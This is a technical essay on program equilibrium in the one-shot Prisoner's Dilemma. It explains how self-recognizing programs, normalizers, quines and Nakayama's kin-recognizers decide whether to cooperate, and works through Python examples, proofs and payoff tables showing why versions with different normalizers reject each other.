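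The rule is not contradictory, since it requires only that p(q) = q(p), which holds if both programs cooperate or both defect. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, study conditions of this kind without running the programs. They look for coherent outcomes, in which every player's action satisfies the condition in that player's program. If both players cooperate exactly when the other does, there are two coherent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If a player's rule is to cooperate exactly when that same player defects, there is no coherent outcome.

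Howard's limit on running time or steps ends the regress, but it gives programs on fast computers an advantage. A fast program that always has time to work out what a slow one will do can play the same action, a strategy Howard calls TAT-FOR-TAT. Against this strategy, a slow program's choice can only lead to mutual cooperation, worth 2 in Howard's payoffs, or mutual defection, worth 1, so it should cooperate.

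Howard imagines several people writing slow programs. Each slow program stores the fast program's text, cooperates with the fast program and with copies of itself, and defects against everything else. Slow programs by different people then defect against each other, while the fast program gets cooperation from every program and does best.

Howard also considers a looser rule, under which programs may run for any length of time but must always stop. A program can then simulate its opponent for N steps. If the simulation finishes within that limit, the program plays the action it predicted for its opponent. Otherwise, it plays D. Larger values of N give a hierarchy of programs.

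These programs always finish, but they don't cooperate with each other. Let p have a limit of N steps and q a limit at least as large, and assume that simulating a program takes more steps than running it. Suppose p's simulation of q finishes within N steps. Then q finished before reaching its own limit, so it must have simulated p to the end, which means q takes more steps than p. But p also simulated q to the end, so p takes more steps than q. This is impossible, so p reaches its limit and plays D. Then q either simulates p to the end and copies its D, or reaches its own limit and plays D as well.

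The argument also applies when both programs have the same N, so even two exact copies defect against each other. To cooperate, they would need to check whether their texts match before running the simulation. Howard makes a similar assumption about the fast program, which gets cooperation from its own copies only if it recognizes them.

The hierarchy has no top. For any program q that always stops, someone can write a program r that stores q's text, runs q to the end when its opponent has that text, and defects against every other program. This r predicts q correctly and always stops, so another program can predict r in the same way. But q cannot also predict r by running it, because each run would have to last longer than the other. Howard concludes that there is no "godlike" program superior to all others.

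*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that simulation can also end without a step limit if each program has a small chance of acting without simulating. A program that only compares texts needs neither a step limit nor this random chance, because it never runs its opponent.

This is still true if the program tidies both texts before comparing them, as long as the tidying only rewrites text and always finishes. A routine that ran parts of the opponent's code, for example to replace a calculation with its result, could loop forever.

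### The verdict decides whether two programs are equivalent

A builder who finds exact equality too strict can use a normalizer, which rewrites source code into a standard form, for example by deleting comments. The program then accepts an opponent if both texts have the same standard form. When both programs compare their opponent with themselves this way, the result of the test determines whether they are really the same, rather than revealing a fact that was already settled.

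Let x and y be programs that use the same normalizer N, and let each have its correct self-text. For every opponent's text t:

```
x(t) = C if N(t) = N(x), and D otherwise
y(t) = C if N(t) = N(y), and D otherwise
```

Suppose N(x) = N(y). Then for every opponent t, N(t) equals N(x) exactly when it equals N(y), so x and y accept the same opponents and therefore give the same output on every input.

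Now suppose N(x) ≠ N(y), and both programs receive the text of x. Program x returns C because N(x) = N(x). Program y returns D because N(x) ≠ N(y). Their outputs differ, so they are not equivalent. They also have no accepted opponent in common, since a text t accepted by both would have N(x) = N(t) = N(y).

Therefore x and y behave identically if and only if N(x) = N(y), so the check's result is correct whether it finds them the same or different.

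For a small example, let the runner pass each program its own text, so that the self-texts are correct. Program x consists of the code for N and this function:

```
def match(self_text, opponent_text):
    return "C" if N(opponent_text) == N(self_text) else "D"
```

Program y is the same file with the comment `# version 2` added at the end. The table gives the actions for two choices of N, where x(y) is again the action of x against y:

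| | x(x) | x(y) | y(x) | y(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N leaves the text unchanged** | C | D | D | C |
| **N deletes comments** | C | C | C | C |

The texts of x and y differ by the same comment in both rows. In the first row, x and y reject each other, as A and A′ did. Python ignores the comment when it runs y, but y reads it as part of its own text. In the second row, the comment has no effect.

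If a program doesn't compare itself with anything, as with DefectBot, a normalizer that gives it and a commented copy different standard forms has missed a real equivalence. But x and y are equivalent only if N gives them the same form, so N doesn't miss an equivalence when it gives them different forms.

The proof depends on correct self-texts, which the encrypted version of `exact_copy` lacks. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, points out that every exact-copy program x has a counterpart z of this kind, which x can exploit. x and z differ under an exact comparison, yet they behave identically because z uses the text of x as its self-text.

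Comments can cause a related problem in quining programs. If the comment `# version 2` also goes into the template, it becomes part of a quoted string, and a routine that deletes comments will leave it there. The two versions then have different standard forms and reject each other. Keeping such comments out of the template avoids this. The self-text then lacks the comment, but this does no harm, since N would delete it anyway.

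### The designer draws the boundary

Van der Hoek and colleagues consider a program that cooperates if the opponent's program has the same meaning as its own, even if the texts differ. They set the idea aside as unrealistic because whether two programs behave the same way is undecidable.

Even a perfect test would not settle whether two programs that both use this rule behave alike. Suppose x and y each accept exactly those opponents that behave as they do. If x and y behave alike, they accept the same opponents, as behaving alike requires. If they behave differently, x accepts its own copies and y rejects them, which is a difference in behavior. Both answers are consistent with the rule, just as mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent when each player cooperates exactly if the other does.

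Whether two programs count as the same therefore depends on the normalizer N, which the designer chooses. If N leaves every text unchanged, each program accepts only exact copies of itself. If N turns every text into the empty text, every program that uses it accepts all opponents and is equivalent to CooperateBot. The proof holds in both cases, but it covers only opponents that compare texts. DefectBot doesn't compare texts, and it exploits any program whose normalizer gives that program and DefectBot the same standard form.

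In a construction from Nakayama's paper, the designer first explicitly chooses a finite set M of instructions that have no effect. Two programs count as kin if both come from the same original by adding instructions from M at the end. An algorithm can check this, so the recursion theorem provides a program that accepts exactly its own kin. All of its kin compute the same function, so they cooperate with one another. If M is empty, the program accepts only exact copies. If M contains even one instruction, it accepts infinitely many texts, because a programmer can add the instruction any number of times.

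Two such programs with different originals still reject each other, even if their designers chose the same M. A designer cannot prevent this by accepting every kinship-recognizing program, whatever its original, because Nakayama proves that no algorithm can decide whether a given text is such a program. The designer has to accept a narrower group.

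## Why two variants with different normalizers reject each other

Howard saw in 1988 that self-recognition easily splits a population. Anyone can copy the BASIC program, add a few spaces to one of its lines and make the same change in the DATA statement that quotes the line. The new program accepts its own copies, but it and the original reject each other. Howard expected many such types, each cooperating only with its own type, "although the differences between types are minute".

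The builder has to change both places, or the program will reject its own copies. The spaces also have to go inside the line, because BASIC drops blanks at the start of a DATA string. Within those limits, each additional space creates another type.

Larger differences also make programs reject each other. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two agents that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld imagines one programmer writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writing "if they are different, defect, else cooperate", which is enough to stop the programs from recognizing each other. Filan replies that these two programs do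 behave differently, since each compares the opponent with its own text.

A normalizer removes the extra spaces, and a more thorough one could also handle the reversed condition. But the normalizer is part of the program's text, and two builders working separately will probably write different ones.

### Two programs that tidy up differently

The two programs in this example, A and B, both receive their own text from the runner as an argument. Program A ignores comments and spacing:

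```
import ast

def N(text):
    return ast.unparse(ast.parse(text))

def match(self_text, opponent_text):
    return "C" if N(opponent_text) == N(self_text) else "D"
```

Python's `ast.parse` turns source code into a syntax tree, a description of the code's structure that leaves out comments and spacing. `ast.unparse` turns the tree back into text, always in the same layout.

Program B does this too, but it also renames variables:

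```
import ast

def rename(tree):
    ...      # in each function, variables become v1, v2, v3, ...

def N(text):
    return ast.unparse(rename(ast.parse(text)))

def match(self_text, opponent_text):
    return "C" if N(opponent_text) == N(self_text) else "D"
```

The dots stand for the working code of `rename`, which numbers the variables of each function in the order in which they first appear. (Both programs also need a line that returns D if `ast.parse` fails. Given a C++ program, it stops with an error, and the program would otherwise return no action.)

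Researchers use both kinds of tidying for other purposes. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can tell from the code of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategy if it will always cooperate with a cooperator. They removed the comments from 239 strategies and later replaced all the names with meaningless strings, so that the models had to rely on the logic. The best model's accuracy fell only from 87.6% on the original code to 84.2% with all names replaced. Renaming a variable does not change what those strategies do, because they never read their own source code. The choice of normalizer matters for A and B because they do read theirs.

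Let a and b be the texts of the two programs, and N_A and N_B their normalizers. The pairings come out as follows:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | What the programs find | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | N_A(a) = N_A(a) | C, C | 3, 3 |
| A | B | N_A(b) ≠ N_A(a) and N_B(a) ≠ N_B(b) | D, D | 1, 1 |
| B | A | the same two inequalities | D, D | 1, 1 |
| B | B | N_B(b) = N_B(b) | C, C | 3, 3 |

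The inequalities hold because b contains the function `rename` and a does not. Both normalizers remove cosmetic differences from the texts they read, but `rename` is working code, so removing comments or renaming variables leaves it in place.

### Why B's greater tolerance does not help

B ignores everything that A ignores and variable names as well, so one might expect B at least to accept A. To see what the extra tolerance achieves, let A2 be program A with the variable `text` renamed to `source`, and let B2 be program B with the same change. Each row of the table gives the actions of one program against the four opponents:

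| | A | A2 | B | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | D | D | D |
| **A2** | D | C | D | D |
| **B** | D | D | C | C |
| **B2** | D | D | C | C |

B accepts B2, whereas A rejects A2. B's normalizer also gives A and A2 the same standard form, so B can detect that they differ only in their names. But B only checks whether an opponent's standard form matches its own, and neither A's nor A2's does. B therefore rejects both, and its extra tolerance only makes it accept more versions of itself.

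### What the split costs

Suppose a large population contains k equally common types, each of which accepts only its own. A player meets its own type with probability 1/k and gets 3, and meets another type with probability 1 − 1/k and gets 1. The average payoff is

3 × 1/k + 1 × (1 − 1/k) = 1 + 2/k.

| Types (k) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average payoff** | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

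With two types, players lose half of the gain from cooperation, and with ten types little is left. Players in small tournaments score somewhat below the formula because they don't play against themselves. With ten players and five types, each player meets its only copy in one of its nine games, so it averages 1 + 2/9, or about 1.22, instead of the formula's 1.4.

B's tolerance of renamed variables raises its users' scores if enough builders share it. Suppose ten builders copy program A and each renames the variables differently. They now have ten types, so every game between them ends in mutual defection, with 1 point each. If all ten had started from B, they would have had one type and earned 3 points each per game. In a large population where half the players use B and the other half is divided equally among five renamed versions of A, the B players average 2 points per game and the A players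 1.2.

A version used by a share p of the population averages 1 + 2p. If the population contains only A and B, with no renamed copies, B does better than A only when more than half of the players use B. The first few players to adopt B, the more tolerant version, average barely more than 1, while players using A average nearly 3. A builder who knows which version is most common should therefore submit it, even if its normalizer is worse.

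### Acceptance requires identical acceptance sets

The example depends on the particular code of A and B, but the barrier is general. A program's *acceptance set* is the set of all texts it accepts. A normalizer is *sound* if it gives two programs the same standard form only when they behave the same on every input. For programs like A and B, an input is a pair of a self-text and an opponent's text.

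Soundness rules out a routine that renames every variable to `x`, because `a - b` and `b - a` would both become `x - x`. Numbering the variables avoids this, but Python calls such as `f(a=1, b=2)` refer to parameters by name. A renamer that overlooks such calls can give the same form to two programs that pass their arguments in opposite orders.

If a self-comparing program x has a sound normalizer N and accepts y, then x and y accept exactly the same programs.

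For the proof, write x(s, t) for the action of x when it receives s as its own text and t as its opponent's. By its rule, x returns C exactly when N(t) = N(s). Since x accepts y, N(y) = N(x), and because N is sound, x and y return the same action for every pair of inputs. For any text t:

```
y accepts t  means  y(y, t) = C      the runner passes y its own text
             so     x(y, t) = C      x and y compute the same function
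             so     N(t) = N(y)      by the rule of x
             so     N(t) = N(x)      because N(y) = N(x)
             so     x accepts t
```

Each step also works in reverse, so y accepts exactly the texts that x accepts. The proof is shorter for quining programs. Their only input is the opponent's text, so soundness directly implies that x and y respond the same way to every opponent.

Two variants with sound normalizers and correct self-texts therefore accept each other only if they accept exactly the same texts. Acceptance is then mutual, because x accepts its own copies and y accepts the same texts as x, including x itself. One-sided acceptance requires an unsound normalizer or a wrong self-text.

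The result gives a second proof that A and B reject each other, one that does not use the function `rename`. Suppose B accepted A. B ignores variable names, so it would also accept A2. But A rejects A2, so A and B would have different acceptance sets, which the result rules out. Therefore B rejects A. If A accepted B, the two would have the same acceptance set, and B would accept A. Therefore A also rejects B.

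This argument applies whenever one program ignores some change to the other's text that the other does not. So B's tolerance is an obstacle to accepting A. A builder who improves a normalizer so that it ignores one more kind of change therefore creates a new type, which cannot be compatible with the old version as long as both normalizers are sound.

Equal tolerance isn't enough either. Two builders can write routines that produce the same standard form for every text but do so with different code. If one of them removes comments with `ast` and the other with a hand-written loop, their programs still have different standard forms, and they reject each other. The same happens if the last line of A instead reads

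```
    return "D" if N(opponent_text) != N(self_text) else "C"
```

This is Oesterheld's reversed condition. Both lines return the same action when given the same two texts, so a sound normalizer could treat them as the same, but A's normalizer has no rule for this. A builder can add a rule for this variation and then for the next, but the list will never be complete, because a complete normalizer would have to decide whether any two given programs are equivalent. *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?* (Levine and Szentes, 2006) shows that no algorithm can do this.

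### The quotation trap

In quining programs, renaming a variable can cause the same problem as a comment in the template. Take a version of B that builds its own self-text:

```
def match(opponent_text):
    template = '...'
    my_text = template.format(hole=repr(template))
    return "C" if N(opponent_text) == N(my_text) else "D"
```

A second builder renames the variable `my_text` to `own` in the template file and runs the build script, which regenerates the quotation. The new program is a correct quine and differs from the first only in a variable name, which N is supposed to ignore, but the two programs still reject each other.

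| | First program | Second program | After normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the code** | `my_text = template...` | `own = template...` | `v3 = v2...` in both |
| **In the quotation** | `my_text = template...` | `own = template...` | unchanged, so still different |

The normalizer renames the variable in the code but not in the string. It leaves strings unchanged because changing one can change what a program does. For example, the actions `"C"` and `"D"` differ only in the contents of a string.

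If the builder had renamed the variable in the code but forgotten to rename it in the template, recognition would still have worked, because the quotation would have stayed the same and the outdated self-text would still have matched after normalization.

Howard's extra spaces cause the same problem. A normalizer for BASIC could ignore spacing in the working lines, but if it left the DATA statements unchanged, the spaces in the quoted line would still make the two types differ.

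One repair is to normalize the quoted copy as well. The routine finds the string stored in `template`, treats it as code and renames its variables too. It should do this only for that string, because `"C"` and `"D"` are also valid Python code, each a single name, and a renamer that treated every string as code would turn both into `v1`. The program would then accept a copy of itself with the two actions swapped, and that copy would defect against it.

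Even if the normalizer changes only the quoted copy, it can delete text that affects how the program runs. Suppose an opponent adds the comment `# {oops}` to its quoted copy and leaves its code unchanged. The normalizer deletes the comment, so the program using it finds a match and cooperates. But when the opponent runs, `format` treats `{oops}` as a placeholder and fails because it has no value for it. If the rules count a crash as D, the opponent gets a payoff of 4.

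A safer repair is to check the quotation against the code and then leave it out of the comparison:

1. Read the stored string out of the opponent's text, and rebuild a full text from it in the way the program rebuilds its own.
2. Return D if the result differs from the opponent's text by even one character, or if rebuilding it causes an error.
3. Otherwise, replace the stored string with an empty one in both programs, normalize what is left and compare.

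The renamed program passes because its quotation correctly describes its code, which matches after renaming. The program with `{oops}` fails at step 2. Howard's English algorithm also checks that the quotation is a copy of the instructions, but it requires the instructions to match exactly.

Both builders need to include the repair in their programs from the start. If only one adds it, that builder has changed the normalizer and created a new type. Programs that receive their own text as an argument avoid this problem because they contain no quotation.

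### Nakayama's families of programs

Nakayama's kin-recognizing programs compare other programs with themselves, but allow some differences. They ignore any instructions from the set M at the end of a program. These instructions have no effect, and computability theorists call adding them "padding".

If M contains m instructions, there are mⁿ ways to add n of them to the end of a program. With two instructions and up to ten additions, one original has 2,047 versions, including itself. Nakayama calls a program a predecessor of every text that padding can produce from it. Each program has exactly one ancestor, found by deleting M's instructions from the end of the program until no more can be deleted. Two programs are kin if and only if they have the same ancestor.

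The ancestor is therefore a standard form, and removing the padding is a normalizer. This normalizer is sound because the removed instructions have no effect. An algorithm can check kinship because an ancestor is never longer than its descendants, which leaves finitely many candidates.

Kinship must also be transitive, so if x is kin to y and y is kin to z, x is kin to z. Padding guarantees this because y has only one ancestor, which x and z must both share. In a later paper, Nakayama replaces padding with three general assumptions about a program's descendants. An algorithm can decide which programs descend from a given program, no descendant has a smaller code number than that program, and two programs' sets of descendants either do not overlap or are nested. The last assumption arranges programs in family trees. Without it, y could descend from two unrelated programs and be kin to both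 x and z even though x and z were not kin to each other.

Members of one family cooperate because padding does not change which opponents a program accepts. A padded version of a kin-recognizer e still contains the self-text of e, but this does not prevent cooperation because both programs have the same ancestor.

Programs from different families defect against each other. The journal version of Nakayama's later paper mentions four programs x, y, z and w, where x is kin to y and z is kin to w, but x is not kin to z. If all four play one another, each program gets 3 points from the game with its kin and 1 point from each of the other two games, for a total of 5. If all four belonged to one family, each would get 9.

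The set M is part of the design, so adding one more instruction to it creates a new family, for the same reason as with A and B. If the new program accepted the old one, it would also have to accept the old one padded with the new instruction, but the old program rejects that padded version.

Nakayama proves that a family is evolutionarily stable. Every member defects against outsiders, so an outsider gets at most 1 against any member, while members get 3 against one another. The proof applies to every kind of outsider, so a few newcomers from a family with a larger M fail against an established family, just as a few DefectBots do.

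Nakayama regards the barrier between families as a natural consequence of basing cooperation on kinship rather than a defect. Still, two players who have written kin-recognizers from different families score less than the 3 points each they could have had. Nakayama considers a rule that accepts kin-recognizers of every family, but no algorithm can identify them.

The published argument for this has a gap, because it relies on Rice's theorem, which covers only properties of the function a program computes. Whether a program is a kin-recognizer also depends on its text, since a program outside the family can compute the same function as a member without accepting copies of itself.

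The conclusion that no algorithm can identify kin-recognizers is still correct. Given any program p, we can write a program x that accepts its kin and, when it reads a stranger's text, runs p for as many steps as the text has characters. It then returns C if p has finished and D otherwise. If p never finishes, x rejects every stranger, so it is a kin-recognizer. If p does finish, x accepts every stranger whose text is long enough, so it is not a kin-recognizer. An algorithm that could identify kin-recognizers could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

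Nakayama's proposed rule would fail even with a perfect test for kin-recognizers. Under that rule, x cooperates with y exactly when both are kin-recognizers. If x were a kin-recognizer, it would accept kin-recognizers from other families. But a kin-recognizer accepts only its own kin, so x cannot be one. The rule therefore makes x defect against every program.

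## When one program accepts the other and is rejected

When two kin-recognizers from different families meet, both defect and each player gets 1. If program x accepts y and y rejects x, x's player does worse and gets 0, while y's player gets 4.

One-sided acceptance often arises when a builder tries to get different versions to recognize each other. The builder can easily make a program accept more opponents, but that does not make those opponents accept the program.

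### Two conditions that rule it out

The earlier result about acceptance sets implies that a self-comparing program x is safe from one-sided acceptance if its normalizer N is sound and its self-text is correct. A direct proof is shorter and shows where each condition matters. For a quining program x and any opponent y:

```
x accepts y  means  N(y) = N(x)        x's self-text is correct
             so     y behaves like x   N is sound
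             so     y(x) = x(x)
             and    x(x) = C           x's self-text is correct
             so     y accepts x
```

If the runner passes each program its own text, the third line becomes y(y, x) = x(y, x), which is C because N(x) = N(y).

Both conditions concern x alone, so a builder can make x safe without knowing who else will play. The proof assumes nothing about y, which may be full of mistakes or written to exploit x. But x's soundness does not protect y. If y's normalizer is unsound, y may accept x while x rejects y, and then y's player gets 0.

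Duclaux and colleagues rely on the same kind of guarantee for programs that search for proofs instead of comparing texts. They assume that the proof system is sound, meaning that every statement it proves is true. One of these programs, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, so it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It may fail to find a proof for an opponent that would have cooperated, just as a sound normalizer may give different forms to two programs that behave alike. In either case, the program can miss out on the 3 points for mutual cooperation.

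### Leaving the normalizer out of the comparison

Programs A and B rejected each other because their texts contain different normalizers. A builder might conclude that the normalizer should not count, since it only tidies up text and the decision is made in `match`. The following program, L (for lenient), is program A with a normalizer that also blanks out the body of any function called `N`:

```
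import ast

def N(text):
    tree = ast.parse(text)
    for part in tree.body:
        if isinstance(part, ast.FunctionDef) and part.name == "N":
            part.body = [ast.Pass()]
    return ast.unparse(tree)

def match(self_text, opponent_text):
    return "C" if N(opponent_text) == N(self_text) else "D"
```

L reduces its own text and the text of A to the same standard form:

```
import ast

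def N(text):
    pass

def match(self_text, opponent_text):
    return 'C' if N(opponent_text) == N(self_text) else 'D'
```

L therefore accepts A. But A's normalizer removes only comments and spacing, so it leaves in place the loop in L's version of `N`. A's own text has no such loop, so A rejects L, and L's player gets 0.

The idea works if both builders adopt it. Suppose a second builder writes a lenient program that also renames variables, and puts all the renaming code inside `N`. Each program blanks out the part where they differ, so they accept each other and both players get 3. Among honest builders, this would remove the barrier between versions.

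It fails against a builder who puts something else inside `N`. Program F has the same text as L except for this function:

```
def N(text):
    return object()
```

In Python, `object()` creates a new object each time, and two such objects are never equal. The comparison in F's last line therefore always fails, and F defects against every opponent, including its own copies. L blanks out the body of F's `N`, finds a match and cooperates. These are the payoffs among the three programs:

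| | A | L | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **L** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **F** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

L scores less than both A and F against each of the three opponents. All three programs have the same `match` function, but its result depends on whether two values returned by `N` are equal. The way `N` is written therefore determines when the program cooperates, and L ignores `N`.

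Howard compares self-recognition with the green-beard effect from evolutionary biology. A gene might give its carriers a visible label, such as a green beard, and also make them altruistic towards anyone with that label. Mutants with the beard but without the altruism could then exploit the carriers. Howard argues that a program that compares complete texts is not vulnerable to such mutants, because the label is the gene itself. L gives up this protection because its label is only the text outside `N`, which a program can have without being altruistic, and F has that text.

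Howard also suggests comparing only the subroutine that the opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and ignoring the rest of its program. This still compares the code that makes the decision, but it is safe only if the ignored code can't change what the subroutine does. In Python, for example, if a file defines two functions called `match`, the second replaces the first. A program that compared only the first could accept an opponent that never uses it.

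Tests based on similarity have the same weakness. Suppose a program receives its own text as an argument and cooperates with any program whose text is at least 95% the same. An opponent can copy the program and swap the letters `C` and `D` in the last line. The copy differs by two characters, so the original cooperates with it, but the copy defects against any program similar to itself, including the original. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner include a similarity-based cooperator among the language-model players they study.

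A normalizer can also be unsound by accident if it parses a program's text differently from the language that runs it. This happened in *The Darwin Game*, a tournament held on the forum LessWrong in 2020. A group of players agreed to include the same code in their programs, and each program checked whether its opponent had that code too. One member used a character that the check treated as a line break but Python did not, so the check found the shared code on separate lines, while Python skipped it as part of one long comment. The other members' programs accepted this program as a member of the group, although it followed a different strategy, and it won the tournament.

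The builder of L may not notice the mistake, because L cooperates with its own copies and a test against A shows that L accepts A, as intended. The builder must also check A's action to see the problem. To prevent this mistake, the builder can restrict the normalizer to changes that never affect what a program does, and use the language's own parser to make them. If two texts have the same standard form but produce different actions on some input, the normalizer is unsound. Testing many inputs can reveal such a case but cannot prove that none exists.

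### A stale self-text

One-sided acceptance can occur even when the test is exact equality, which is as strict as a test can be. Let x be the quining program `exact_copy`. Its builder adds a comment at the top of the file and forgets to add it to the template:

```
# version 2
def exact_copy(opponent_text):
    template = '...'      # the same string as before
    my_text = template.format(hole=repr(template))
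    return "C" if opponent_text == my_text else "D"
```

Call the edited program z. Its template is unchanged, so `my_text` is still the text of x. Each row gives one program's action against the two opponents:

| | x | z |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | C | D |
| **z** | C | D |

The two rows are identical because x and z compute the same function. Both accept the text of x and reject everything else. So when z meets x, z cooperates and x defects, and z's player gets 0. When z meets a copy of itself, both defect and each player gets 1. Before the edit, the program would have earned 3 against x and 3 against a copy of itself. The comment changed the text that opponents read without changing what the program does.

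The normalizer is sound here, since it leaves every text unchanged. The proof fails because z's self-text is wrong. The program x behaves like z, as the second line of the proof requires, so x(z) = z(z). But z(z) is D, because z does not accept its own text.

A builder can also make the opposite mistake, adding the comment to the template but not to the code. The program then computes the text of the fully updated version as its own, so it accepts that version, which rejects it. An unfinished edit makes the program accept a release that rejects it, which is the previous release if only the code changed and the next release if only the template changed.

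### Nakayama's self-sacrificing player

The stale quine z is what Nakayama called a "self-sacrificing" program. In the first version of Nakayama's paper, a program is self-sacrificing if it defects against its own copies and cooperates with some other program. A simple example is a program that cooperates with every program except itself. Nakayama is more interested in programs that cooperate with a given exact-copy program x and defect against every other text, including their own.

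Any program z that computes the same function as x but has a different text is such a program. Like x, z accepts only the text of x, so z rejects its own copies, and x rejects z.

In the same paper, Nakayama extends the proof to kin-recognizers, which accept every program that shares their ancestor. If x is a kin-recognizer, there is a program z that accepts all of x's kin although none of them accepts z. The proof compares two sets of programs:

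1. The first set contains all of x's kin. An algorithm can decide whether a program belongs to it.
2. The second set contains all programs that compute the same function as x. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a program belongs to it.
3. All of x's kin compute the same function as x, so the second set contains the first. The sets cannot be equal, because an algorithm can decide membership in only one of them. Some program z therefore computes the same function as x without being kin to x.
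4. Since z behaves like x, it accepts x and all of x's kin. They all reject z because it is not kin to them, and z rejects its own copies for the same reason.

This proof does not show what z looks like, but for Nakayama's padding construction one is easy to find. A kin-recognizer ignores instructions from the set M only at the end of a program. Putting an instruction that has no effect at the beginning gives a new program that computes the same function but has a different ancestor.

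Nakayama calls z altruistic and finds it "somewhat surprising" that such a program exists for every kin-recognizer. Nakayama attributes this to bounded rationality. If programs could recognize every program that behaves as they do, x would accept z, and z would not be self-sacrificing. A builder who meant to submit a self-recognizing program would consider z faulty.

To see how z would fare in a population, Nakayama adds it to the payoff table. Each row here gives one program's own payoff against the four opponents:

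| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | x | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **x** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **z** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of these four programs, only x is evolutionarily stable. Nakayama concludes that z dies out as long as x is in the population, and suggests this would explain why such one-sided altruism is rare in real life.

The table also shows that players using z average 3 points per game less than players using x, whatever the share of each in the population. If a share p of the players use x and the rest use z, a player using x averages 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p points per game, and a player using z averages 1 − p. Even a single copy of x in a large population of z would get 4 points in almost every game, while the others would get 1.

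Without x, however, z scores the same as DefectBot. It scores 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot or a copy of itself. A builder who tests z against these opponents sees it run without errors and never get exploited. The only warning is that two copies of z score 1 each instead of 3. The loss to x appears only when somebody submits the previous version, which is likely if that version was ever public.

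Nakayama's result concerns types that reproduce according to their payoffs. It offers little reassurance to people who write these programs, because anyone who edits a quine by hand can create a new stale program.

Generating the program from a single template prevents the mistake, as does a rule that gives each program its own text. Oesterheld generally assumes that every program has direct access to its own source code, in which case the text a program treats as its own cannot be out of date.

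A builder who uses a quine can detect the fault by running the finished program on its own text. If the normalizer is sound, passing this test rules out one-sided acceptance. Let z be the program and s its self-text, whether or not s is correct. If z accepts its own text, then N(z) = N(s). Any program y that z accepts also has N(y) = N(s), so N(y) = N(z). By soundness, y behaves like z and therefore accepts z.

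The test says nothing about whether the normalizer is sound. L passes it and is still open to exploitation.

### A new release that lists the old one

Suppose version 1 of a program accepts only exact copies of itself. Its builder publishes a version 2 and wants it to cooperate with players who still use version 1. The obvious solution is to store the old source code in the new program:

```
V1_TEXT = "..."      # the complete source code of version 1

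def match(self_text, opponent_text):
    if opponent_text == self_text or opponent_text == V1_TEXT:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Version 2 accepts version 1 and cooperates, but version 1 defects because version 2's text differs from its own. Version 2's player therefore receives 0. Without the stored text, version 2 would also have defected, and its player would have received 1. The list changes version 2's result only against version 1.

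Version 1 cannot simply contain a matching entry for version 2, because its builder would have had to know the text of version 2 in advance. That text also contains all of version 1, so a version 1 that quoted it in full would have to be longer than itself. Storing hashes instead brings back the problem that each program's hash must be known before the other program can be written. Lists that let both versions recognize each other require a different design from the start.

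In the proof's terms, the list is another unsound normalizer. It has the same effect as giving both versions the same standard form, even though they behave differently. Version 2 accepts its own text, which version 1 rejects.

The problem grows if each release lists all earlier ones. Every version then cooperates with the older versions, which all defect against it. If three versions are equally common in a large population, they average the following points per game:

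| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each release lists all earlier ones** | 3.67 | 2.33 | 1 |
| **No lists** | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Versions 1 and 3 both get 3 from their own copies, but version 1 gets 4 from each of the other two versions, while version 3 gets 0. With such lists, players who install the latest release do worst, so they have a reason to go back to the oldest one.

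One owner who runs both versions and cares only about their total score might still want the list, because the two versions then earn 4 points between them instead of 2. In a program game between separate players, however, all 4 points go to the player who did not upgrade.

A one-way list can be safe if the listed program responds to what the other program does. Howard's slow programs can safely list the fast program because the fast program forecasts their action and plays the same one. Version 1 only compares texts, so being on version 2's list doesn't affect its action.

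The builder of version 2 can easily overlook that version 1 rejects it. Version 2 passes tests of whether it accepts version 1 and its own copies. Players who still use version 1 have no reason to complain, since they now get 4 instead of 3. The fault shows up as a payoff of 0 for version 2 in every game it plays against version 1.

The builder can prevent this by running the old release on the new release's finished text before adding the old release to the list. One run is enough, because version 1 only compares two strings and always finishes. If the old release returns D, the new release should not list it.

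## Ways to make different versions recognize each other

Two versions can cooperate safely only if each accepts the other, so their builders have to agree on something before submitting them. Some methods require agreement on every character of a text. Others require only common rules for the game, but the programs then respond to the opponent's behavior instead of comparing texts.

### Agreeing on a text or a normalizer

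The simplest method is for one player to send the other a program and ask them to submit it too. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld mentions this as a real option for players who can talk beforehand. If they choose the exact-copy program, neither has to trust the other, because that program defects against anyone who breaks the agreement.

Oesterheld is concerned that people may never have a chance to agree on a text if they write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, and the programs do more than play a single game.

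Builders who want some freedom to vary their programs can instead agree on a normalizer, `N`. Each builder copies the published code of `N` and `match` and changes only what `N` ignores. With program B's normalizer, they can write their own comments and choose their own variable names. They still can't improve `N` without creating a new type.

The organizer of the game can remove that obstacle by supplying `N` as a built-in function, as Python does with `len`. A complete program is then two lines long:

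```
def match(self_text, opponent_text):
    return "C" if N(opponent_text) == N(self_text) else "D"
```

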